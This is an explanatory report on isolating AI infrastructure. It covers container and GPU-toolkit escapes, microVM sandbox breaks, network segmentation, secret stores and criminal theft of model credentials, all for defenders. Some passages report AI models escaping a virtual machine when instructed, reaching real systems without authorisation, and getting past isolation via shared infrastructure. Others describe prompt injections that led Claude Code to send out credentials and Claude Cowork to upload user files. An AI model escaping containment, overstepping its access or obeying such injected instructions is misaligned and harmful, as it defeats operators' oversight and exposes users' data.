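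According to *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, the company's own account by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, the engineers knew they needed to encrypt the traffic but thought network isolation gave them more time. They had missed that the two containers shared a network. They removed the two privileges from all model containers less than a day after Wiz suggested it, and that alone was enough to block the attack. Following Alibaba Cloud's advice to remove every privilege a container doesn't need would have blocked it from the start.

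SAP's admission rules blocked the researchers from running as root and from using the other dangerous options they tried, but allowed two settings that looked harmless. These settings let the researchers' container take on the identity of the network proxy that was supposed to restrict it, and the proxy was exempt from the restrictions. Rules that listed the permitted values for each setting, instead of the forbidden ones, would probably have blocked both settings.

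Behind the proxy, six file stores on the internal network required no password, and the researchers found customers' code and training data in them. A deployment service with control over the whole cluster also accepted commands from anyone who could connect. Wiz concluded that protecting these internal services could have limited the proxy's failure to a minor incident instead of a complete takeover.

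These tests can't show how common such weaknesses are, because Wiz chose the platforms and tests that find nothing are seldom published. Wiz also sells security products, and Hugging Face became a customer. All three platforms run code for many customers on shared clusters, so their problems may be rarer at a company that hosts only its own chatbot. The reports also don't establish whether a defender would have noticed a real intruder in time to stop the attack.

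### GPU drivers and the container toolkit

A program uses a GPU through a driver, part of which runs inside the host's kernel. Containers that share a GPU therefore share this large, complicated driver as well as the kernel. They also depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives each container access to the GPU when the container starts. The toolkit does this with administrator rights on the host, using files and settings from the container's image, which a stranger may have written.

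Wiz found two serious flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. One of them, CVE-2024-0132, let whoever wrote a container image make the toolkit mount the host's whole file system inside the container. The toolkit checked file paths before using them, but the paths could change between the check and the use. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments, and it also affected on-premises machines. That estimate reflects how widely the software was installed, and attackers could presumably have supplied an image in fewer places.

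Two of the company's researchers, Ben-Sasson and Riancho, described in a conference talk how they tested the flaw on two cloud platforms. On a Replicate host they found a password for the central queue that carried customers' prompts and answers. Wiz had earlier reached such a queue at Replicate through the shared network connection. Replicate had closed that route, but an attacker who controlled any host could still reach the queue in one step. At DigitalOcean the researchers found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 nodes, and these credentials gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

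NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but Trend Micro found that it was incomplete. Some systems with the update remained open to escapes for some months. Wiz had withheld the technical details for an extended period to give NVIDIA and the cloud providers time to address the problem.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the other flaw, CVE-2025-23266. One of the toolkit's helper programs ran with host privileges but took some of its settings from the container's image, so a malicious image could take over the host. Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin in July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it. The hardening settings described earlier would probably not have helped, because they restrict what runs inside the container and the helper ran outside it. An admission rule that accepts only images the operator has checked and signed would have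 blocked a stranger's image.

Three days after the bulletin, CISA recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw's official entry, that it knew of no exploitation. But attackers do target GPU software. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed that an intruder had used flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to break into containers. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the intruder also breached a hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* notes that NHN Cloud had not identified the driver version or the flaw, so other operators can't yet tell whether they are also vulnerable.

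### Sharing the GPU itself

Containers that share a GPU also share its memory chips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighboring rows. If one of those bits controls access permissions, the program can gain privileges it should not have. NVIDIA had advised turning on error correction, which repairs single changed bits and stopped an earlier attack of this type.

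University of Toronto researchers showed in August 2026 that their GPUThor attack can corrupt a GPU's memory despite error correction. With error correction off, the attack changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards. Error correction repairs one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detects two, but it can miss three. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), a day of attacking one section of an RTX A6000's memory with error correction on produced 11 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. Each detected error stopped everything running on the card until someone reset it.

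The researchers then gained administrator rights on the host of an A6000. An attacker needs only permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU, and the researchers advise operators not to share a card between customers. All four cards use GDDR6 memory. Large AI data centres mostly use cards with a different type of memory, so the result may not apply to them. Defenders who monitor the card's error counters also get a warning from the detected errors.

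An opinion piece in ITOps Times argues that many GPUs do not clear their memory between jobs, so the next program may be able to read parts of the previous program's data, but it gives no measurements. Leftover prompts help an attacker reach other systems mainly when they contain passwords or keys, which employees sometimes paste into chatbots.

Some data-centre GPUs can be split in hardware into partitions, each with its own share of memory and processors. In normal use, this keeps workloads out of each other's memory. But containers on different partitions still share the toolkit and the driver in the host's kernel, so partitioning would not have stopped an attacker from exploiting either toolkit flaw.

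An operator can instead pass a whole GPU to one virtual machine. The driver then runs in that machine's own kernel, so an intruder who exploits it gains control only of the virtual machine they are already in. A GPU can read and write main memory directly, so the host still has to limit which parts it can access. The operator also has to clear the card before giving it to someone else.

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's data while it is in use, so that the host can't read it. Recent GPUs do this too. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures, mainly as a way to protect models, code and data in use.

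Confidential computing helps against lateral movement by an intruder who has reached the host, because they can't easily read passwords from the memory of the virtual machines on it. It doesn't help when the intruder starts inside one of those machines. They are already inside the encryption, so they can use the machine's credentials and open its network connections just as its own software does.

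### Virtual machines under test in 2026

Much of the advice from these tests is to run untrusted code inside a virtual machine. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, describes the microVM as the standard way to run code for AI agents. In August 2026 it offered a million dollars in prizes for breaking the isolation of its Firecracker sandboxes.

Paulos Yibelo, of the security firm pwn.ai, broke the isolation of Vercel's sandboxes within three days, using a flaw Yibelo named PwnEscape. The flaw was in the network code of the host's Linux kernel, not in Firecracker or Vercel's configuration. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that code in a sandbox on Vercel's live service could read the host's memory about 32 bytes at a time, for as long as it kept sending network packets. The flaw could also crash the host or give the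 attacker full control of it, but this happened only on Yibelo's own machines, which copied Vercel's set-up.

Vercel reported that nobody in the challenge read a customer's files or secrets. The challenge is better evidence than most of how strong a boundary is, because many people had a reason to attack the same target. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that it ended with a single critical finding, and praises the sandbox as hardened beyond normal industry standards. The strong microVM still depended on the kernel beneath it, which the Linux developers have changed to block the attack.

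NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an April 2026 flaw in Firecracker that could let an administrator inside a microVM crash the program running it. The administrator might also have been able to run code on the host, but only under unusual conditions, such as a custom kernel in the microVM.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a test in which an ordinary virtual machine did worse. Dinaburg, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an AI model built for security work, to escape from a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer. It escaped three times. The first time, it used publicly known flaws in the host's kernel. After Dinaburg installed every available update, the model used known flaws whose fixes had not yet reached those updates. After Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU from its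 latest source code, the model found several previously unreported flaws.

This was one machine with one configuration, and QEMU is a far larger target than Firecracker. But the middle escape is a problem for everyone who relies on patches, because the machine was fully up to date by any normal standard. Yibelo used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reasoning behind PwnEscape, so operators should probably expect people to find flaws in virtual machines more often than when only a few specialists could look for them.

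### When a hardened container is enough

Wiz argues in *NVIDIAScape* that containers are "not a strong security barrier" and that operators should always add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. Ben-Sasson and Riancho give the same advice and also recommend gVisor. The opinion piece in ITOps Times goes further and treats a container as packaging that provides no real isolation. Alibaba Cloud is more moderate, recommending hardening for AI containers in general and separate kernels for untrusted models and other high-risk code.

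The tests fit the moderate position better than the claim that containers are no boundary at all. An attacker had to control the container's image to use either toolkit flaw. An intruder who breaks into a company's inference server through a bug controls a running program inside an image the company chose. Neither flaw helps them unless they can also replace that image or start new containers. Ordinary hardening was also enough to stop the attack on Replicate's network. Dismissing containers entirely ignores these cases and could discourage operators from applying settings that take very little effort.

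However, a company's own inference server runs untrusted code whenever it loads a pickle file from the internet. An intruder can also take over a trusted program, and then only the shared kernel separates the intruder from the other containers on the machine. For an operator's own software, a hardened container on a patched host seems reasonable if the neighbouring containers hold nothing much more valuable than it does. Code from customers, unknown model files and programs written by AI agents need at least a separate kernel, and preferably a machine with no other customer's data on it.

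Isolating code more strongly does not restrict what it is allowed to connect to. Vercel warns that an agent doesn't have to break out of its virtual machine if the operator has overlooked one open network path.

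## Operators' designs for dividing the network, in the cloud and on premises

Operators also divide the network around their AI systems to close such paths, and several companies have published their designs. These accounts often explain which connections a service needs. They are weaker evidence that the barriers work, because each company chooses what to describe.

Cisco (2026) is unusually frank about the gaps in the defenses of an AI system it built in a lab in Atlanta. The design has five nested boundaries, and an intruder in a pod would have to cross all five to send data to the internet. The outer two are not yet in force because nobody has configured the firewall in the rack. The inner three are running, but Cisco has not tested whether they block forbidden connections from a pod, so its claim that they reduce the blast radius rests on how it configured them.

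### A cloud design, step by step

The company with the parental-leave chatbot could combine measures from several published designs, starting with separate cloud accounts for training, serving and experiments. *Securing AI Workloads in Kubernetes*, from the network security vendor Tigera, warns that experiment clusters often have looser controls than production even though data scientists use production data there. With separate accounts, an intruder who takes over a data scientist's session has no rights in the serving account unless someone has granted them. In the attack-graph example, moving the build system to its own account, with its own administrators, would have removed the only arrow leading to it.

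The training account still has to pass trained models to the serving account. It can write them to a folder that the serving account can only read, which prevents an intruder in the serving account from replacing a model at its source. An intruder in the training account could still plant a malicious file, so the serving account should load only file formats that can't contain executable code.

Next, the company puts its machines on a private network, which the internet can't reach directly. The machines still need the provider's storage, which normally has a public address. A private endpoint gives the storage service an address inside the private network, so the machines can reach it without a route to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes using private endpoints extensively in OpenAI's research clusters on Microsoft's cloud, which keeps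 the clusters' list of permitted internet destinations short. The operator should also restrict the endpoint to the company's own storage, because an intruder may otherwise be able to use it to copy data into storage they rent from the same provider.

The third step is a default-deny rule between pods. In Cisco's design, every namespace (a named division of a cluster) that holds AI workloads starts with a rule that blocks all connections in or out, and the operator then allows the connections each program needs. The chatbot can look up internal names and send questions to the AI gateway, but it can't use the gateway's administrative functions or contact the inference server directly. The rules identify pods by labels, such as "chatbot-backend", because a pod's network address changes when Kubernetes moves it.

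Kubernetes stores network policies but relies on a network plugin to enforce them, and some plugins don't. SocTalk's *CNI + NetworkPolicy Design*, a small operator's design note, gives this as a reason for choosing the plugin Cilium over Flannel. It describes isolation between customers without enforcement as "a claim without backing". Policies appear in the cluster's configuration whether or not they are enforced, so the operator has to attempt a forbidden connection to test them.

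Outgoing internet traffic needs a different filter because standard Kubernetes rules work on addresses, and Tigera points out that the addresses of outside AI services change. The operator would have to allow all encrypted web traffic, maintain a list that keeps breaking, or block services the application needs. A name-filtering proxy avoids this problem by opening a connection only when the gateway requests a site whose name is on the approved list. A network rule blocks all other ways out, so an intruder can't simply go around the proxy.

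The last step is to keep pods away from the metadata service, from which Wiz's researchers obtained a node's credentials at Hugging Face. The service has a fixed internal address, so a default-deny egress rule normally blocks it, but an exception that allows web traffic to any address would make it reachable again. AWS also lets operators limit how many network hops a reply from the service can travel. With a limit of one and session tokens required, the node can still use the service but ordinary pods can't. Pods that share the host's network can bypass both measures, so an admission rule should reject pods with that setting.

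A pod that needs cloud access should have its own identity with narrow permissions. On Google's Kubernetes service, a substitute service at the metadata address can provide this identity without exposing the node's credentials. Operators there should turn on this service instead of blocking the address.

For the chatbot's inference server, the rules might look like this:

| Connection | Rule | Onward route the rule closes |
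|---|---|---|
| From the AI gateway | Allow questions on one port | From other pods to the server |
| To the company's model storage | Allow reading one folder through a private endpoint | To other stored data, or to other systems through an altered model |
| To nodes running parts of the same model | Allow only among those nodes | Between unrelated machines and vLLM's unprotected traffic |
| To the cluster's name-lookup service | Allow internal names only | To outside systems through data hidden in lookups |
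| To the vector database and document store | Block | To internal documents with a stolen login |
| To the control plane | Block | To the rest of the cluster with the pod's token |
| To the metadata service | Block | To the cloud account with the node's identity |
| To the internet | Block | To an attacker's own servers, for tools or stolen data |

An intruder on the server can still read users' prompts, return false answers and attack the few systems the server connects to. Cilium enforces the rules on traffic between pods in the node's kernel, so an intruder who escapes from the container to the node may be able to turn them off. The cloud provider's firewall rules still apply because they act outside the virtual machine. But they usually cover the whole node, so they offer little help if an inference server shares a node with pods that need wider access.

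### Clusters in the company's own building

A training cluster on company premises resembles the supercomputers that research laboratories have long shared among many users. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), the US standards agency's guidance for such systems, divides a cluster into four zones. Users log in through the access zone, the only one that connects directly to outside networks. Their programs run in the computing zone and keep their files in the data storage zone. Administrators run the system from the management zone, which they reach through the access zone and a second, separately protected login.

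The management zone needs the most protection, partly because of the controllers built into modern servers. These are small computers that work independently of the server's processor and operating system. Administrators use them to restart a machine that has stopped responding or to install a new operating system. An intruder who takes over the controllers could do the same to every server, and installing a new operating system would erase the container settings and firewall rules in the old one.

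Guo and colleagues place the controllers on a dedicated management network that only authorised administrators can use. They describe several physical networks as "highly recommended". NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of a reference design for clusters of up to 576 nodes, likewise states that ordinary users never need direct access to the controllers. But its management network is only partly separate physically. It has its own switches near the servers, then joins the main Ethernet network as a virtual network on shared equipment. This saves cabling, but a configuration error on the shared switches could connect the two networks.

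NVIDIA's design also announces routes for the management network to the customer's own network, so office computers may be able to reach the controllers unless a firewall between the two networks blocks them. In Cisco's lab, the controllers of both clusters are in one address range, on two switches. The clusters' main data networks are separate but share a routing table, so traffic can pass between them unless another rule blocks it.

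Job schedulers, such as Slurm, give intruders another route. They need high privileges because they start programs on many nodes for many users, so an intruder who takes over the scheduler may be able to act as any of those users. Guo and colleagues add that, depending on the cluster's configuration, root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster. If so, an intruder could take over the cluster from one privileged container. SealingTech's *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing* describes a design that puts an interface in front of the scheduler to check each user's cryptographic identity and permissions. The interface limits what users can request, but it wouldn't contain an intruder who already controls the scheduler.

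Shared file systems are also a risk because most rely on each node's operating system to enforce permissions. Guo and colleagues warn that an attacker who can connect their own machine to the file system controls all the data on it and may gain privileges in other zones. They advise against connecting machines outside the cluster's security boundary unless the file system itself authenticates users. Encrypting the whole file system doesn't isolate users from one another, but giving users or groups separate keys does. One NVIDIA design uses shared file storage for both home directories and cluster services. An intruder with write access to all of it might be able to interfere with those services as well as read users' work.

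The login directory can undermine all of these divisions. Guo and colleagues place the cluster's login service in its management zone, but many companies find it simpler to use the company directory, so that employees have one password. An intruder who takes over that directory can then add an account to the cluster administrators' group. A firewall between the offices and the cluster wouldn't stop this, because the cluster has to rely on the directory's records. Keeping administrators' accounts in a separate directory would, but the company then has a second set of accounts to maintain.

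Large data transfers also make ordinary firewalls harder to use. Guo and colleagues report that the machines that move data in and out of a cluster often aren't behind a conventional firewall, because it would slow them down too much.

### Networks between GPUs

GPUs training a large model across many servers have to exchange data constantly. With direct memory access, a network card can read or write another server's memory without involving its operating system. Guo and colleagues note that such traffic may bypass the kernel and lose its protections. Rules that Cilium enforces in the kernel don't apply to traffic that bypasses it, and a firewall on the Ethernet network can't inspect that traffic if the GPUs have their own network.

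That network often uses InfiniBand, a high-speed technology. According to NVIDIA, a central program called the subnet manager configures every InfiniBand network card and switch. Operators divide the network into partitions, and Oracle, which rents out GPU clusters, says each packet carries a 16-bit key identifying its partition. Servers can communicate over InfiniBand only if they share a partition. NVLink, which connects GPUs even more closely, has its own partitions. Because a server can be well isolated on Ethernet but open to its neighbours on InfiniBand, operators need matching divisions on all these networks. Netris (2026) sells software that sets up these divisions and keeps checking them.

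NVIDIA claims that even an intruder with root on a server can't override the partition keys, because the network card or switch enforces them. Oracle assumes that its customers have root and found that it needed controls that InfiniBand didn't provide by default. Both accounts can be true, because a partition can separate ordinary traffic while leaving the messages that configure the network open to abuse. A newer NVIDIA security profile adds keys for those management messages and a list of approved hardware identifiers.

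Outside tests suggest that the weak point is how providers configure their hardware. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) examined companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Hedgehog, which sells network automation, recounts two of the findings. At one provider, misconfigured InfiniBand keys let a single customer see 532 hostnames and endpoints. This is much less serious than controlling the servers, but the customer should not have been able to see them. At another provider, servers belonged to both an isolated partition and the default one, which broke the isolation.

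Some network cards, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, have their own processors and can filter a server's traffic outside the host, before it reaches the network. In the set-up that Mirantis calls "Zero Trust mode", the card is isolated from the host's operating system, so an intruder with root on the host shouldn't be able to change the rules. This addresses the weakness in Cilium's rules, which depend on the node's kernel. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes software that sets up the separation automatically when it assigns a server to a customer. NVIDIA has since extended the approach to traffic between GPUs.

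The cards have their own controllers, which NVIDIA's reference design connects to the management network. An intruder who reaches that network may therefore be able to attack the cards as well as the servers. Manufacturers' descriptions are also the main evidence about these cards. Cisco's lab has cards for a fast network between GPUs, but Cisco left that network out of the design it tested.

### Who controls each layer

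Most of the same layers exist in the cloud and on premises, but different people control them.

| Layer | Who controls it in the cloud | Who controls it on premises | What a mistake can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and their controllers | Provider | Operator | Every server on the management network, possibly including several customers' |
| Network between GPUs | Usually the provider | Operator | Other teams' or customers' GPU servers |
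| Firewall rules | Operator, through the cloud account | Operator, on its own equipment | The systems behind a missing rule |
| Accounts and permissions | Operator | Operator, often in the company directory | In the cloud, potentially machines, storage and network rules together |
| Rules between pods | Operator | Operator | Other pods in the cluster |

AWS applies the four zones of Guo and colleagues to its own cloud. AWS News' *Building a secure and compliant HPC environment on AWS following NIST SP 800-223* (2024) lists services for each zone, such as private networks for the access zone and configuration records for the management zone. Customers don't have to secure the server controllers, which is one of the hardest jobs on premises. But an intruder who steals a cloud administrator's identity gains control of the firewall rules, storage and machines at once. On premises, separate systems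 usually control these, though one directory account may give access to all of them.

In GPU clouds that rent out whole servers, the customer may have root on the server while the provider runs the networks that connect it to other customers' servers. CoreWeave states that each of its nodes has only one tenant, but customers can infer little from that about the networks between nodes. *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), from the software company vCluster, describes a provider that gave each customer a separate control plane but let customers share nodes. vCluster says the provider ignored its recommendations. A customer looking at the control plane might well have thought they had a private cluster.

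A contractor's mistake can also break a company's isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security evaluations because a third party's environment was misconfigured, and then gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. An operator that relies on someone else's boundary should test it from the inside and keep credentials out of the environment in case the boundary fails.

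The cloud is probably safer for a small company because a large provider has more people to look after the hardware and networks. An organisation with experienced network staff may be as safe on premises, and its mistakes don't expose other companies' systems.

### What frontier developers report

OpenAI's 2024 account is one of the more detailed descriptions of a leading AI developer's research clusters. The clusters block outbound traffic by default, use admission rules to limit containers' privileges and network access, and run some higher-risk tasks in gVisor. Access to storage that holds model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) needs approval from several people and expires after a set time. OpenAI also hired an outside firm to try to break in, but the account does not give the results. OpenAI deliberately withholds details of how it detects intruders, which is reasonable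 but leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the system works.

A short list of permitted internet destinations doesn't protect the shared services inside a network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got past their isolation in July partly by exploiting flaws in shared infrastructure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists removing potentially vulnerable shared services among the changes that followed.

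Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports more than 100 security controls against the theft of model weights, covering entry, lateral movement and extraction. One of them limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, for example, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, which gives defenders time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and did not publish the rate. Such a limit does little to protect credentials, because a stolen key is small enough to leave in a fraction of a second.

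Other statements are too general to test. In a document for its government partners, OpenAI lists "zero-trust architecture" and "hardware-backed security" among its protections. Cilium lists OpenAI as a user. This suggests that the plugin works on very large clusters, but it doesn't show which connections OpenAI blocks.

Developers' safety policies have a similar problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them. These policies cover much more than networks, and a company may do better in practice than its documents suggest. Still, a description of a network is much more useful when it names a specific connection and reports what happened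 when someone tried to make it.

### Network rules or identity checks

Operators disagree about whether to rely mainly on network rules, which limit what systems can connect to, or on identity checks, which limit what each user or program can do once connected. Supporters of identity checks point out that some connections must stay open and that an intruder can use them.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Cowork runs an AI agent's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with a proxy that limits which internet addresses the virtual machine can contact. The proxy permitted connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list.

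Anthropic fixed the flaw by making the proxy also check for the session token issued to that virtual machine and reject requests without it. Anthropic describes an entry on such a list as "a capability grant", because it allows everything that anyone can do at that address. The chatbot's gateway has the same weakness. It must contact outside model providers, so an intruder in the gateway could send documents to their own account with one of those providers.

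Network rules matter because identity checks can't stop an intruder who acts through a legitimate user or program. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, a programming agent, a malicious prompt with instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 repeated runs. The employee, the agent and the credentials were all genuine. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

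Network rules are also essential where software doesn't check identity. vLLM doesn't check it for traffic between its nodes, and the internal file stores that Wiz found at SAP didn't check it either. Adding a login to each service would be better in the long run, but an operator can usually block unwanted connections much sooner.

Some designs blur the distinction between network-based and identity-based controls. Cisco describes its rules between pods as identity-based because they follow labels instead of addresses, but a label doesn't prove identity the way a cryptographic key does. An intruder inside a pod has that pod's label, and anyone who can create pods may be able to choose a label that gives them wider access. Operators can also combine the two approaches by restricting a cloud credential to the company's private network, so that a thief can't use it elsewhere.

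An operator should block every connection that a service doesn't need, because this stops intruders even if they have genuine credentials. But the remaining connections may still link most hosts through shared services, as in the networks that Basta and colleagues modelled. For those connections, the operator has to rely on identity checks and narrow permissions.

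## Criminal intrusions and the credentials that AI servers hold

Narrow permissions matter most once an intruder holds a genuine credential, and AI servers are a good place to find one. Intruders went after credentials in all three break-ins that Microsoft reported in August 2026, and in two of the break-ins they also mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machines.

### Three workloads that Microsoft investigated

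One victim ran LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway. The intruder probably got in through the gateway's public interface by combining two flaws, one that let logged-in users run commands and another that weakened the login check. Once inside, they could read the gateway's environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Operators often put passwords there for convenience. In this case the variables included a connection string, a line of text with a database's address, username and password.

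The intruder used the connection string to log in to the gateway's database and copy its records of models and the keys the gateway had issued to teams. Such records can also contain the model providers' keys. The intruder then installed mining software, added their own login key to a service account and removed other criminals' miners. Microsoft reports no movement beyond the database.

Network segmentation has to leave the gateway's path to its database open. But the intruder's program looked for the database connection string in the environment, and it would not have found the string there if the operator had kept it in a managed secret store.

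Another victim ran RAGFlow, which answers questions from a company's documents and stores the model provider keys that each team enters. The intruder first gained access to RAGFlow's container, though Microsoft could not tell which flaw they had used. The intruder then changed the application's startup files so that it loaded a hidden program every time it started. Whenever someone entered a new provider key, the program sent the intruder a copy while RAGFlow kept working normally. The stolen keys gave access to accounts at outside model providers. Microsoft saw no cryptocurrency mining and no interactive session.

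A secret store would not have protected the keys, because the hidden program copied each one before RAGFlow stored it. A read-only file system, one of Alibaba Cloud's recommended container settings, would probably have stopped the intruder from changing the startup files. An egress rule that allowed traffic only to the model providers would also have blocked the outgoing copies.

The third victim ran Kestra, the workflow server with access to Docker's control socket. A flaw let the intruder skip the login and define a workflow, which Kestra then ran. Through the socket, the intruder read the environment variables of the other containers on the machine and started mining. Leaving the socket unmounted would have protected those containers. If some workflows have to start containers, the operator can run those workflows on a machine that hosts nothing else of value.

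The intruder later collected more data and saved it in Kestra's own storage for workflow results. Anyone who could still get past the login could presumably read it there, so an egress rule alone might not have kept the data from leaving.

### A gateway that ended up mining

In July 2026, the security company Darktrace described a simpler case in a report that KBI.Media reprinted as *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*. The foothold was an AWS virtual machine named LiteLLM-Proxy, whose cloud identity had access to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several developers. The machine's operator had left remote login open to the internet. Darktrace saw many brief connection attempts that looked like password guessing, but could not confirm that any succeeded. On 12 June, the machine downloaded a file of about 3.4 megabytes from a server that apparently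 hosted cryptocurrency mining software, and minutes later it began contacting a mining service.

The next day, someone used a different account's permanent key from an unusual location to try to list and call Bedrock models and create a new user. The model requests failed, and Darktrace found too little evidence to link this activity to the mining. If the same intruder was responsible, they had some route from the machine to the cloud account. Otherwise, the known intrusion reached only one virtual machine.

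Closing remote login to the internet would have removed the most likely way in. The machine's access to Bedrock was harder to remove because the gateway needed it, but the operator could have restricted it to the models that employees used.

### The trade in stolen model access

Criminals can also sell access to the models. Sysdig, a cloud security company, defines LLMjacking as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials or exposed interfaces, and dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024. By November 2026 it had become a business with specialised roles. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on break-ins that the company's incident responders handled that year, describes some groups that break in and others that run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen keys and sell access to the models those keys unlock.

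One such service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in eight hours") (Antipov, 2026) reports Google's estimate that the service had passed almost $1 million in costs on to a single victim. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that several other victims lost more than $100,000 in one day.

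In several incidents described in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), the intruder turned on model services that the organisation had never enabled. Any cloud credential that can enable a paid service is therefore worth stealing, even if it belongs to an ordinary web server.

A stolen key from a model provider usually gives access to only one account at that provider. The damage is a large bill and perhaps some exposed data, but the key doesn't help the intruder reach the company's own systems. A stolen cloud credential is more dangerous because the same identity may have rights over storage, machines and other accounts. Antipov reports that some of the intruders searched internal code repositories and databases for more passwords, created hidden accounts and added login keys so they could return. In one case they used a flaw in LiteLLM to gain administrator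 rights.

### How far the intruders went

Most of these intruders seem to have stopped once they could make money. One who went further started with a permanent AWS key left in a publicly readable storage folder. Sysdig, which investigated the attack, said the key belonged to a user that the victim had probably set up to automate tasks in Bedrock. According to Techlomedia's *Hackers Used AI to Take Over an AWS Account* (2026), that user had limited access to Bedrock, could view a wide range of other services, and could read and change Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand.

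The mistake was giving the stolen user permission to change functions. A function runs under its own role, a named set of permissions that a program can take on. By rewriting a function, the intruder could use that role's permissions as well as the stolen user's. Securitricks' *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026) reports that the intruder went on to use 19 AWS identities, call Bedrock models and start GPU machines. An attack graph shows this kind of permission as an arrow from the user who can change a program to everything that program can do.

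These cases can't show what share of intruders stop at mining or key theft. Victims tend to notice both, because miners keep contacting outside services and stolen model access runs up a large bill. An intruder who quietly reads a document store with a stolen login may never appear in a report. The companies that published the cases sell security products or services, and they describe what their own tools and investigators saw. Darktrace, for example, had no logs from inside the virtual machine, so the intruder may have read the machine's credentials without Darktrace being able to detect it.

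Still, the intruders who stopped early were not necessarily blocked. The LiteLLM intruder left with credentials they could use later or sell to someone more ambitious.

### Secret stores

A managed secret store is a service that keeps passwords and keys encrypted and gives each one only to the programs allowed to have it. When the gateway starts, for instance, it proves its workload identity to the store and requests one provider's key. The store checks the gateway's permissions, returns the key and records the request. Nobody has to write the key into a configuration file, and the operator can replace the key in one place.

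Keeping passwords in a secret store would have protected the containers next to Kestra, because their environment settings would have held no passwords for the intruder to read through the Docker socket. But some operators fetch a secret from the store and then copy it into an environment variable, which removes this protection. The program should instead fetch the secret itself and keep it in memory.

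Memory isn't completely safe either. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that intruders on Wiz's decoy servers searched LiteLLM's running process for its master key. An intruder who controls the gateway can also request any secret that the store lets the gateway read. A secret store works well against leaked files, neighbouring containers and simple theft programs. If an intruder can run arbitrary code inside the gateway, the store helps mainly by recording requests and limiting which secrets the gateway can obtain.

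### Short-lived tokens

A program in a cluster can often use a token tied to its workload identity instead of a permanent key, so there is no permanent key to steal. The cluster signs a token that names the pod's service account, the service the token is meant for and the time it expires. The cloud provider checks the signature and exchanges the token for temporary credentials with the permissions of one role.

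Permanent keys caused several of the known break-ins. The intruder in Sysdig's case found one in public storage, and Sugue reports that others came from public code repositories. Red Sky Alliance describes a case, investigated by the security company Fortinet, in which an intruder used a leaked permanent key with administrator rights to create a user and subscribe to models. Temporary credentials copied to the same places would probably have expired before anyone found them.

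Short credential lifetimes help much less when an intruder uses stolen credentials immediately. In an incident that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, credentials left a cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in an inference pod. An intruder that fast has plenty of time to use a token that lasts an hour.

Using temporary credentials everywhere also makes theft easier to detect. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* notes that legitimate production programs almost always call Bedrock with temporary credentials. If someone suddenly uses a permanent key to list the available models and call one, the operator has good reason to investigate. A company whose own programs still use permanent keys loses that signal.

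External model providers may accept only permanent keys, so a gateway often has to hold a few. These keys most need to be kept in a secret store.

### A broad role and a narrow role

Suppose an intruder steals a token that is valid for one hour from the worker that processes uploaded documents for the company chatbot. The worker has to read new uploads and call the embedding model, and it uses a separate login for the vector database. The table compares what the intruder can access with the token under a role assembled quickly from ready-made permissions and under a role written for this job.

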